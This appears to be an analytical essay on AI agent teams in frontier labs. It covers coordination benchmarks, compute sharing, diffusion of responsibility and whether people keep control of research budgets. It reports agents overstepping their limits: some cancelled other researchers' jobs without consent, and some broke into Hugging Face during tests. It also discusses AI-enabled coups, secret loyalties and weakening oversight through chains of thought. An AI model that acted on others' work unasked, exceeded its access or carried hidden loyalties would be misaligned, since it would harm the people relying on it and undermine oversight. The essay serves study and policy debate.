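*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a similar problem with traffic. Agents that had all received the same warning kept avoiding the less crowded road, even though journeys on the other road were long.

A lab with a thousand copies of one AI researcher could receive a thousand proposals for much the same experiment. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers the similarity of today's agents a severe limitation, but expects labs to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because models are easier to alter than brains.

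### Two agents working on the same code

The January tests come from *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents have to add different features to the same open-source software. The features are compatible but tend to involve the same parts of the code. The agents work on separate machines and can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if both features pass their tests. For comparison, a single agent also tries to write both features.

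Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded 25% of the time. In an experiment on 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent as much as a fifth of their steps on messages to each other. The messages reduced clashing edits but didn't significantly increase success. In one case, two agents carefully agreed on who would edit which lines, but never discussed what values their code should use.

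Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent knew its partner's plan but acted as if the partner wouldn't follow it. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. The other 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as unanswered questions. So two copies of the same model with the same goal can still lose track of what the other is doing.

The researchers suspect that training is partly to blame. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't check, because users sometimes try to mislead them. That habit hinders coordination when a partner truthfully reports a change on another machine.

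Two later tests used newer models and more organized teams. *Relic* (2026) presents a system for organizing agents and compares it with ordinary pairs on 47 of the tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6. The project's own rerun in May, CooperBench (2026), used GPT-5.5 and let the agents share their code through git, a standard tool for combining programmers' work. It also tried teams with a lead, a shared task list and a shared scratchpad.

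| Model | One agent | Ordinary pair | Organized pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 50% | 25% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (47 tasks) | 55% | 28% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | 61% |

Ordinary pairs of Opus 4.6 agents still did half as well as one agent, so a newer model wasn't enough by itself. GPT-5.5 pairs nearly matched a single agent, but they could also see each other's code, which may explain part of the improvement. Organization seems to have helped with both models. However, the 60% for Opus 4.6 is only two more successes than the single agent had, which could easily be luck. The GPT-5.5 result is more reliable because it covers more than 600 tasks, though the team had the advantage of a second agent and took longer.

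The team did much worse when part of its shared notes was removed. In trials of about 50 tasks each, the full GPT-5.5 team passed 31, compared with 20 without the task list and 15 without the scratchpad. After its partner had finished, the lead typically spent another two minutes or so combining the two features, about as long as the partner had worked in total. Most of the full team's failures were merged programs that didn't run. Merging the features is a small version of the job that OpenAI's Post-Training Frontiers team does.

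### Which work suits a team?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave teams and single agents similar computing budgets, so the computing a team used for coordination left less for the task itself. The agents in a team either worked separately, debated, had a central coordinator, or combined central coordination with debate.

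The best result came from financial analysis, where a central coordinator raised average accuracy from 34.9% to 63.1%. The work was easy to divide, since one agent could study the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations.

On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team scored between 39% and 70% below the single agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although the crafter could see the inventory and look up the recipe itself.

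Across all the tasks, the average effect of using a team was almost exactly zero. The researchers' most robust finding was that extra agents help little, or do harm, once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and older or smaller models.

*TeamBench* (2026) suggests that the pattern holds for newer models, though perhaps not at the same threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did poorly alone, gained 20 percentage points from working in a team. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 13 models, gained only 2.2 points, even though it solved just 35.6% of the tasks alone.

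If this pattern holds, each new generation of models will need teams for fewer of the old tasks. But a frontier lab also has tasks that no single agent can do yet. According to *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), OpenAI used a large number of agents working together to produce its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Few benchmark tasks are close to that size.

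Better models may also cope better with larger teams. In *CoCoBench* (2026), where agents plan physical tasks together, the average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively steady, while a small open model's success rate fell by more than half. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for the most efficient number of agents for building web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams.

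### Agents sharing a compute budget

Paliskara and colleagues tested agents on a task much closer to dividing a lab's chips. Four to 16 researchers each had an agent with a queue of jobs, and all shared an overnight computing budget. In one case the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. The agents could start jobs and could shrink or stop them, including other people's. The score was the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value.

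| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent acting for everybody | 64% | 32% |
| An agent for each researcher, able to send messages | 30% | 12% |
| An agent for each researcher, without messages | 7% | 2% |

In bigger teams, many agents did nothing. With GPT-5.6-sol, 82% of the agents in teams of four acted at least once, but only 25% did in teams of 16. Sonnet 5's share dropped even further, from 66% to 10%.

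GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Someone has to cut jobs when there isn't enough compute for all of them, but a researcher probably wouldn't want a colleague's agent to decide to cut their overnight job.

Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent acting for everybody.

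Having a lead may matter less than knowing the order of priority. In another test, four agents had to get their users' code changes into a shared program before a deadline, but there wasn't enough time to include every change. Teams achieved about 80% of the possible value, compared with more than 90% for the single agent. With a lead, an agreed order of priority and an instruction to drop the last change, they reached 97%. But Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead. OpenAI's ranking of projects presumably has some of the same effect, since staff who know the priorities can settle many questions themselves.

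These agents served different people, so they weren't a team in the economists' sense of having only common interests. But conflict doesn't explain all their failures. In a third test, agents had to book urgent patients into a full clinic. When the medical facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all of them by the end in 80% of Opus 5's failures, but the patient still didn't get a proper appointment. Opus 5 teams did better when the agents couldn't message each other directly and relied on shared notes and the calendar.

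In the last test, agents placed group food orders and booked trips. The agent completing the order had nearly always been sent the important request, but had it in its context only about half to two-thirds of the time. The researchers reran Opus 5's failed attempts with software that blocked agents from placing an order until they had read their messages. With this change, 73% of the reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without it.

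Modest fixes brought large gains, but each environment needed a different fix, and the researchers first had to work out what was going wrong. For example, letting only a lead place the order hardly helped in the food and travel test.

### When safety is nobody's job

People tend to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it, which psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility". Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

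The agents could not both catch 95% of sepsis cases and meet the cost target. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Sending the other 73 home cost $500 each, which brought the average to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to lower costs.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, each coder working on one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A lab can't assume that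 a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the whole program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Across the five models, the single agent's detection rate was 24 points higher than the team's. The difference fell to about four points once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. They conclude that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap.

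This is good evidence but not proof. The researchers observed the three behaviours rather than assigning them at random. They also labelled the transcripts using another Claude model that had access to each run's outcome. The behaviours explained the gap much less well on the news task. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and neither it nor *Worse Together* tested GPT-6 Astra.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. The responsible coder seems to have helped by getting the program tested and repaired. The written requirements hardly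 affected testing, so they probably helped by making the coders more cautious in their own parts.

Naming one agent as lead, with authority over the whole program, lets that agent step in while the others keep to their own work. Just encouraging agents to step in more often wouldn't solve the problem, because users usually want them to stay within their assigned tasks. Agents that go beyond those tasks can end up stopping other people's jobs, as the GPT agents did.

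AI agents won't necessarily help each other, even without careers or rivalry to get in the way. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a test in which an agent lost nothing by helping and was instructed to help. Across eight models, the more capable ones weren't reliably more cooperative.

### How many researchers can a lab use at once?

If two research teams do the same work, the second result is nearly worthless. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, argues from this that the speed of automated research depends on how much of it can usefully happen at the same time. He calls whatever helps researchers divide work and combine the results "parallelization technology", and gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example. In his model, whichever of two things is scarcer sets the limit:

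effective research = the smaller of (research effort available, research effort that can be used in parallel)

The usual growth models have no such limit. He explained on Epoch AI's podcast that progress in these models can become as fast as you like if you add researchers quickly enough.

Suppose that each doubling of the number of researchers makes progress 50% faster. Going from 1,000 researchers to about a million takes ten doublings, so progress becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as fast. But if the lab can find useful work for only 8,000 of them at once, just three doublings count, and progress is about 3.4 times as fast. (The numbers are invented.)

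Experiments account for some of the limit on how much adding AI researchers can speed up research. Each step of a training run has to wait for the one before, so a lab with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish a long one sooner. Coordination accounts for the rest, since a million AI researchers have to find different things to do and learn from each other's results.

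Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-off improvement in coordination, for much the same reasons as Patel and Dai. After that, progress depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing supply of researchers, AI could improve itself as explosively as the usual models predict. If it falls somewhat behind, the explosion is slower. If it falls far enough behind, automation may speed up progress without causing it to keep accelerating. He still thinks automating research will probably lead to an explosion in technology, but says forecasts of when it will happen are missing an important number.

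Nobody has a good estimate of how much more progress larger groups of agents make. Trammell suggests giving groups of increasing size the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring each group's progress in a fixed time. The experiments so far are much too small to settle this. The largest teams in *Worse Together* had 52 agents, while forecasts of automated research involve millions.

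The evidence gives some reason for optimism about early progress on coordination. Task lists, priority orders and rules about reading messages are simple ways to help agents work in parallel, and they brought large gains with very little effort. Anthropic's agents also shared their findings while making rapid progress on their safety research problem. Later gains may be harder once labs have used up the simple fixes.

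### Old problems and new ones

Some problems of human teams should mostly disappear with AI agents. A lab doesn't have to spend months bringing a new copy of an agent up to date, outbid a rival to keep it, or decide whose name goes first on its paper. None of the failures in these experiments came from an agent protecting its career.

Like human teams, agents still need to know who owns which part of the work, what matters most, and whether a colleague has done what it promised. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes giving agents separate parts of the code before they start, then merging each change before anything that depends on it. Human engineers have long divided up programs in much the same way. But agents need the plan earlier, because they work in seconds and can finish before a warning about a clash arrives.

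People in offices also interfere in each other's work unasked and leave messages unread. A lab may find these problems easier to control in agents, because it can prevent an agent from stopping other people's jobs or from acting before it has read its messages. It would be harder to make senior staff read their messages before acting.

The main problem without a close human equivalent is that copies of a model are so alike. People in one office can fall into groupthink, but they start out with different minds. Sharing information can make the problem worse. In CooperBench's May rerun, 32% of the ordinary GPT-5.5 pairs submitted identical code because each agent had copied the other's work, and they lost one of the two features in the process.

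Mixing different models in one team has worked poorly so far. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web research task. Those with a central coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored only two points higher, and most of that gain seemed to come from the stronger model.

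## Could a lab be reorganized around AI systems?

Labs have so far mostly added agents to organizations that they designed for people. They could instead decide afresh which choices people make and which ones they leave to AI systems. Here are three possible designs:

| Design | What people decide | What AI systems decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directed agents | Each agent's task, which projects get chips, what goes into the model | How to carry out each task |
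| Delegated budgets | The goal, the size of the budget, what goes into the model | Which ideas to test within the budget |
| AI allocation | The lab's general aims, whether to release a model | Which projects get chips, what goes into the model |

### One proposal in three labs

Suppose a researcher thinks a model would write better code if it learned from records of programmers fixing bugs as well as from finished programs.

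In a lab where researchers direct AI agents, a researcher might ask one agent to collect the records, another to write the training code and a third to check the results. By evening she has a small experiment. She then has to ask her manager for more chips, wait for the next ranking of projects, and argue with the team that puts the main model together. The agents have sped up the work she could already do alone, but she still has to persuade as many colleagues as before.

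A researcher's own attention also limits how much her agents can do. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, and that a few people can still gain from 30 or 40 (*Lossy self-improvement*, Interconnects, March 2026). He doubts that many people could come up with 300 to 400 tasks for agents every day.

In a lab with delegated budgets, leaders might give a group of agents 5% of the research chips for a month, with the goal of raising coding scores without making the model's writing worse. A researcher can add her idea to the agents' list, or an agent may come up with it first. The agents can test it alongside hundreds of others without a manager approving it or even knowing about it. They then drop most of the ideas and try to combine the rest.

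People in this lab still argue, but mostly at the beginning and end of the month. At the beginning, they argue about which goals deserve a budget and how large it should be, so a researcher who cares about bug fixes would lobby for a goal that her idea serves. At the end, someone has to decide whether the agents' best combination goes into the main model.

When an AI system allocates chips, it ranks a researcher's proposal against thousands of others from people and agents. It might give her enough chips for a small test at noon, add more at three o'clock because the test went well, and take them all back at midnight because another project has made hers redundant. It also decides whether her change goes into the model. A large project could get its chips this way without collecting credits from twenty colleagues, as it had to in Google Brain's internal market. If her project loses, she can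 ask the system for its reasons. The lab might also let her appeal to a person, but every appeal brings back some of the work the lab was trying to remove.

Having one AI system rank all of the lab's projects for funding is also riskier than giving a group of agents its own budget. Agents with poor research taste waste the budget they were given, but if the ranking system has poor taste, the lab may have no well-funded projects that the system ranked low, and so no evidence that the rankings were wrong.

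### What labs have tried

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use directed agents, since people at both companies still decide what to research. Neither has announced that an AI system ranks all its projects or allocates its chips among them.

Delegated budgets already work on a small scale. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent run its own experiments on a chip, for example to reduce a model's prediction errors. A person writes the instructions, chooses the measure of success and reads the results in the morning. In the subtitle of *Auto-research*, adlrocha writes that the feedback loop is automatic, but "knowing what to optimise for isn't".

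Autoresearch needs very little organizational work because it has one goal and nobody else is competing for the chip. Lambert thinks this makes it a poor guide to frontier research. A model with fewer prediction errors isn't always more useful to customers, and in his view the best researchers make many ideas work together. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a set of methods for automatically finding better model designs, but AutoML never changed his job.

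Agents have since done well on a somewhat harder task. Import AI (2026) reports on Locus, a system built by the company Intology to improve small language models. Using Claude Opus 5, Locus scored 44.7% on PostTrainBench, compared with 34.1% for Opus 5 without special software and 41.8% for a stronger model, Fable 5. Given more compute, it produced versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model from Alibaba, that did better overall than the version tuned by Alibaba's staff. Agents with a clear goal and enough compute can therefore already beat a developer's official release, at least at this size. Lambert had warned in March that scores on this benchmark would soon become misleading, because over 90% of the difficulty in good post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance.

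Agents did badly on a test with a vaguer goal. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team centred at Princeton University describes giving agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of AI use and computing. The papers' human authors reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both attempts.

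Most of the agents' failures were the kind a lab would worry about when delegating a budget. They proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly gave them up after trying them on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. They also finished hours early with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to spend it.

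Two papers is a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the attempts, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The Princeton team acknowledges it is known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress, and says it recruited collaborators who don't all share that view. One reader pointed out that some of the faults, such as bad budgeting, may come from the software around the model, not the model itself. If so, a lab could fix them without waiting for a better model, much as Intology raised Opus 5's score.

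Another system, The AI Scientist, carries out a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. It did produce better papers when it had more compute to search among possible experiments, according to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*. One of the papers passed the first round of peer review for a conference workshop, though the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Decoder that the AI researcher OpenAI wants by March 2028 will consist of many agents and work on complex problems in fields from mathematics to economics and politics. He imagines "a whole research lab in a data center", with people in charge and setting the goals. In his September essay, he wrote that the core challenge is to build automated research so that people remain part of the process of improvement, rather than simply to build it.

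The larger the compute budget people hand over to AI agents, the less people would still decide themselves. If the agents get 5% of OpenAI's research chips, the company's leaders still decide how to use the rest. With 95%, the agents would have to divide most of the lab's compute among themselves, so the lab would in effect have put AI in charge of allocation, even if a person approved the total.

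### Old factories and new motors

Companies can take decades to reorganize around a new technology. The economist Paul David gave the best-known example in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity did little for the productivity of American factories until the 1920s.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried its motion to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, put them in lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

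Many owners needed a new building to get these gains, but they had little reason to tear down a factory that still made money. Fast-growing industries benefited earlier because they had to build new factories anyway.

A lab with directed agents is a bit like a factory that installed a large electric motor but kept its old shafts. Its researchers can test an idea in a day, but its leaders may still rank projects every month or two, a schedule that suits projects that take months. If agents finish most of their projects in a day or two, chips could stay assigned to the wrong project for weeks.

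In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the researchers behind the Princeton test, had already put AI in the same class as electricity. But an AI lab should be able to reorganize faster than a factory. Agents' instructions, permissions and task lists are text and software, so a lab can change them in an afternoon, without any construction, and try ten arrangements side by side. Its staff also understand the technology and mostly want to use it.

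New companies, like the owners of new factories, have no old organization to protect. In *What happens when AI starts building itself?*, Brandom (2026) interviewed Richard Socher, whose startup Recursive Superintelligence has raised $650 million to build a model that finds its own weaknesses and redesigns itself without human involvement. The startup still needs chips, however, and $650 million is about half a percent of what Meta expects to spend on capital projects in 2026.

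A factory owner who rebuilt around electric motors could expect them to work in much the same way ten years later, but a lab that reorganizes around one model's weaknesses may find that the next model, released months later, has different ones. For example, a lab that had banned agents from working in pairs after the first CooperBench tests would have had to reconsider within months, once pairs did nearly as well as a single agent.

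The changes that involve people will probably be the slowest. A research director whose job is to divide compute has to agree to let a system do it, and the teams that lose out have to accept the result. That could take a few years, but it seems unlikely to take forty.

### Will people keep control of the large budgets?

Lambert's March essay replied to forecasts of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then improves itself even more efficiently. He expects "lossy self-improvement" instead, in which models become central to building their successors but friction keeps progress closer to linear than explosive. He attributes this friction to the narrow range of research that agents can do, diminishing returns from adding more agents, resources, and politics.

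According to Lambert, the improvements agents make today come from small experiments that cost less than $1 million a day, while a frontier lab has billions of dollars' worth of research compute. With that much at stake, he says, people will always argue about who gets the chips and which bets to make, and research leaders will oversee both the AI systems and the researchers. He thinks labs are unlikely to set aside billions of dollars' worth of compute for AI systems to run experiments from start to finish. He concedes that politics alone wouldn't slow progress much, but considers it more important for people who fear that AI will slip out of human control.

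Competition could weaken that control without anyone deciding to give it up. If agents with a budget of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, find improvements at a lower cost than human-led teams do, leaders have a good reason to double that budget next quarter, and a stronger one if a rival has just done so. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Willison (2026) quotes what appears to be Anthropic's account of its "compute multipliers", improvements that let it get more from the same chips. According to that account, Anthropic expects Claude to find them entirely by itself, and they give the company an advantage that is hard to copy.

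The number of AI workers would push leaders the same way. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each frontier lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI, beginning within a year or two. Leaders who had to rank 30,000 projects instead of 300 would probably read AI-written summaries and approve the ranking AI suggested. People could then still sign every large budget, as Lambert predicts, while AI systems did almost all of the judging.

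But competition is also a reason to delegate carefully, because a lab falls behind its rivals if AI systems waste a quarter of its chips on poor ideas. Leaders therefore have an incentive to hand over a decision only when AI makes it about as well as they do, or a little worse but much faster. They would probably delegate small experiments first and the largest training run last, because a large run that fails can waste months and is expensive to repeat.

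Lambert (2026) returned to the subject six months later in *Where I stand on RSI*. He accepts that designing and testing experiments will soon become ten times faster, but he doesn't expect the same for coming up with hypotheses and building intuition. He thinks people underestimate how much of science consists of communicating with colleagues and agreeing on standards, and he expects the main bottleneck to become how fast people can understand results. If experiments take half of a project's time, doing them ten times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

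Researchers disagree a lot about how soon anyone will get past such limits. Lambert cites a podcast in which three of them guessed when AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive. John Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders, said about two years, and Beren Millidge found that plausible. Charlie O'Neill said five to ten years, because of the difficulty of absorbing information and deciding which experiment to run next. (Lambert had an AI model summarize their answers.)

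The leaders of a lab in a race might respond to the bottleneck by accepting changes that pass the tests, without waiting for anyone to understand why they work. This would partly continue existing practice. Pachocki calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and says the systems they produce can't be fully described. But if a change nobody understood caused trouble, nobody would know where to start looking for the cause.

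Lambert also seems to take organization more seriously than he once did. In March he wrote that politics wasn't a substantial friction, but in his September summary he called resources and politics "a major factor" in building strong models. Between the two, he said on a podcast that researcher skill, alignment and the "org chart" can multiply a model's output several times over, according to *Lessons from Nathan Lambert*, a collection of his remarks. If he is right, labs could gain a lot from a better organization, including one with fewer people.

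Investors might slow this down or speed it up. Lambert doubts that labs can keep spending the same share of their compute on research once they go public and shareholders examine the costs. Shareholders may also want to know which person is responsible for a billion-dollar training run. But they like to hear that research is getting faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report on its acceleration, and that the report came out in the same month that Anthropic planned to go public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic has a financial reason to welcome METR's estimate, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong.

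Other sceptics put more weight on organizations. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to improve quickly but think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They want people to ask next whether drug testing could become faster too.

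A frontier lab is probably the easiest organization in society to change. A hospital that adopts AI has to deal with patients, insurers, regulators and several professions. A lab is a single employer with a young, enthusiastic staff who work almost entirely on computers. Organizational change could therefore be slow almost everywhere while a few labs reorganize quickly.

The three researchers' question about drug trials also applies inside a lab. If approving a change takes a week, a lab under competitive pressure will ask which approvals it can shorten or drop, but competition doesn't guarantee that it will decide quickly. American factories competed with each other, and most still took decades to reorganize, partly because their rivals were just as slow. A lab can keep slow approvals as long as the other labs have them. The pressure to drop them would become much harder to resist once one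 lab did so and visibly pulled ahead.

### What persuasion protects

Some slow approvals are worth keeping. Having to persuade colleagues frustrates researchers with good ideas, but it also limits what a leader with a bad idea can do, because colleagues can refuse to do the work. A leader who wants to skip a safety test today has to find engineers who will skip it, and any of them can object, resign or tell someone outside.

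OpenAI's staff used this power in November 2023, after the board fired Sam Altman. Greg Brockman and Pachocki resigned the same day. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days. Investors had also pressed for his return, but the staff's threat left the board with few options because the company would have been worth very little without them.

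The revolt is an awkward example of staff acting as a check on a powerful executive, because the employees defeated the board that was legally responsible for supervising Altman. Many of them also had shares in the company, whose value the crisis threatened. But the episode does show that nobody could run OpenAI without its employees' consent. If AI systems had done nearly all the work, the outcome would have depended on who controlled the computers. The board could have fired Altman and carried on, or Altman could have ignored the board, and the signatures of 700 people would have made little difference in either case.

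In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Schulman, who signed, added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

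Nobody refused to do anything by signing that statement. The signers included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, Pachocki and Mark Chen, so it was hardly a protest against the companies' leaders. They were also a minority of the industry's staff, since OpenAI alone employs about 4,500 people. Still, governments have a reason to listen to them because they know the work and the companies need them. The same statement would carry much less weight if it came from people whom AI had already replaced.

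*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers an extreme case. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. The paper warns that AI could replace these people, allowing a small group, or even one person, to seize power. The leaders of an AI project or a government could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves. Someone could also build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people use. Or a few officials could keep exclusive access to the systems that are best at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking.

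Lab staff are currently an obstacle to some of this, because a leader who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty would probably need help from people who prepare its training data, run the training and test the result. If agents do these jobs under AI allocation, the leader may need no one's help. Pachocki shares part of this worry and wants to prevent an extreme concentration of power in a world where "a few people operating a large computer" could do what once took thousands of experts.

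Short of a coup, a leader might want to hide a bad test result from regulators or quietly move chips away from safety research. Even human staff haven't always been able to stop such decisions by refusing to take part. The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned and the company carried on without them, though they could at least explain in public why they had left.

One possible replacement is an AI that can refuse orders. Pachocki distinguishes "goal alignment" (roughly, whether an AI tries to do what people ask) from "value alignment" (whether it holds to principles such as honesty even in unclear or hostile situations). An agent with only goal alignment would help a leader with nearly anything, but one that also had value alignment might refuse the same orders a good engineer would.

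Current agents have such principles only in part. According to Pachocki, the agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned. A leader who controls training could also remove an agent's objections before giving the order, which is much harder to do to an engineer.

A lab that replaces people with copies of one agent also has fewer independent chances that someone will refuse. If a plan needs 50 people and each independently has a 5% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the plan instead uses 50 copies of a model with the same 5% chance of objecting, and they all decide alike, the chance stays at 5%. Real colleagues influence each other, so 92% is too high for them, but they are unlikely to be as similar as copies.

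Davidson and colleagues also recommend that AI projects adopt and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to their most advanced systems with several parties. They want governments to supervise these projects more closely and to buy the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Sharing access deals most directly with the loss of human helpers, because a group planning to misuse its AI would face others with AI just as good, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse these systems.

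Audits depend heavily on what the lab lets the auditor see. Pachocki would like governments to require safety standards for continued development, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. He also says one of OpenAI's main ways of checking its models, reading their chains of thought, is becoming less reliable. An auditor with a few weeks' access would have to find a hidden loyalty that the lab's own staff might miss. Employees are there every day and sometimes notice things nobody asked them to look for.

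A lab could also require three people from different departments to approve certain decisions, such as any change to the values it trains into its agents or any transfer of chips away from safety work. These decisions are much rarer than experiments, so the approvals needn't slow research much. The three would need access to the evidence, time to read it, and protection from being fired for saying no. Even then, a determined leader could win over or replace three people much more easily than 700.
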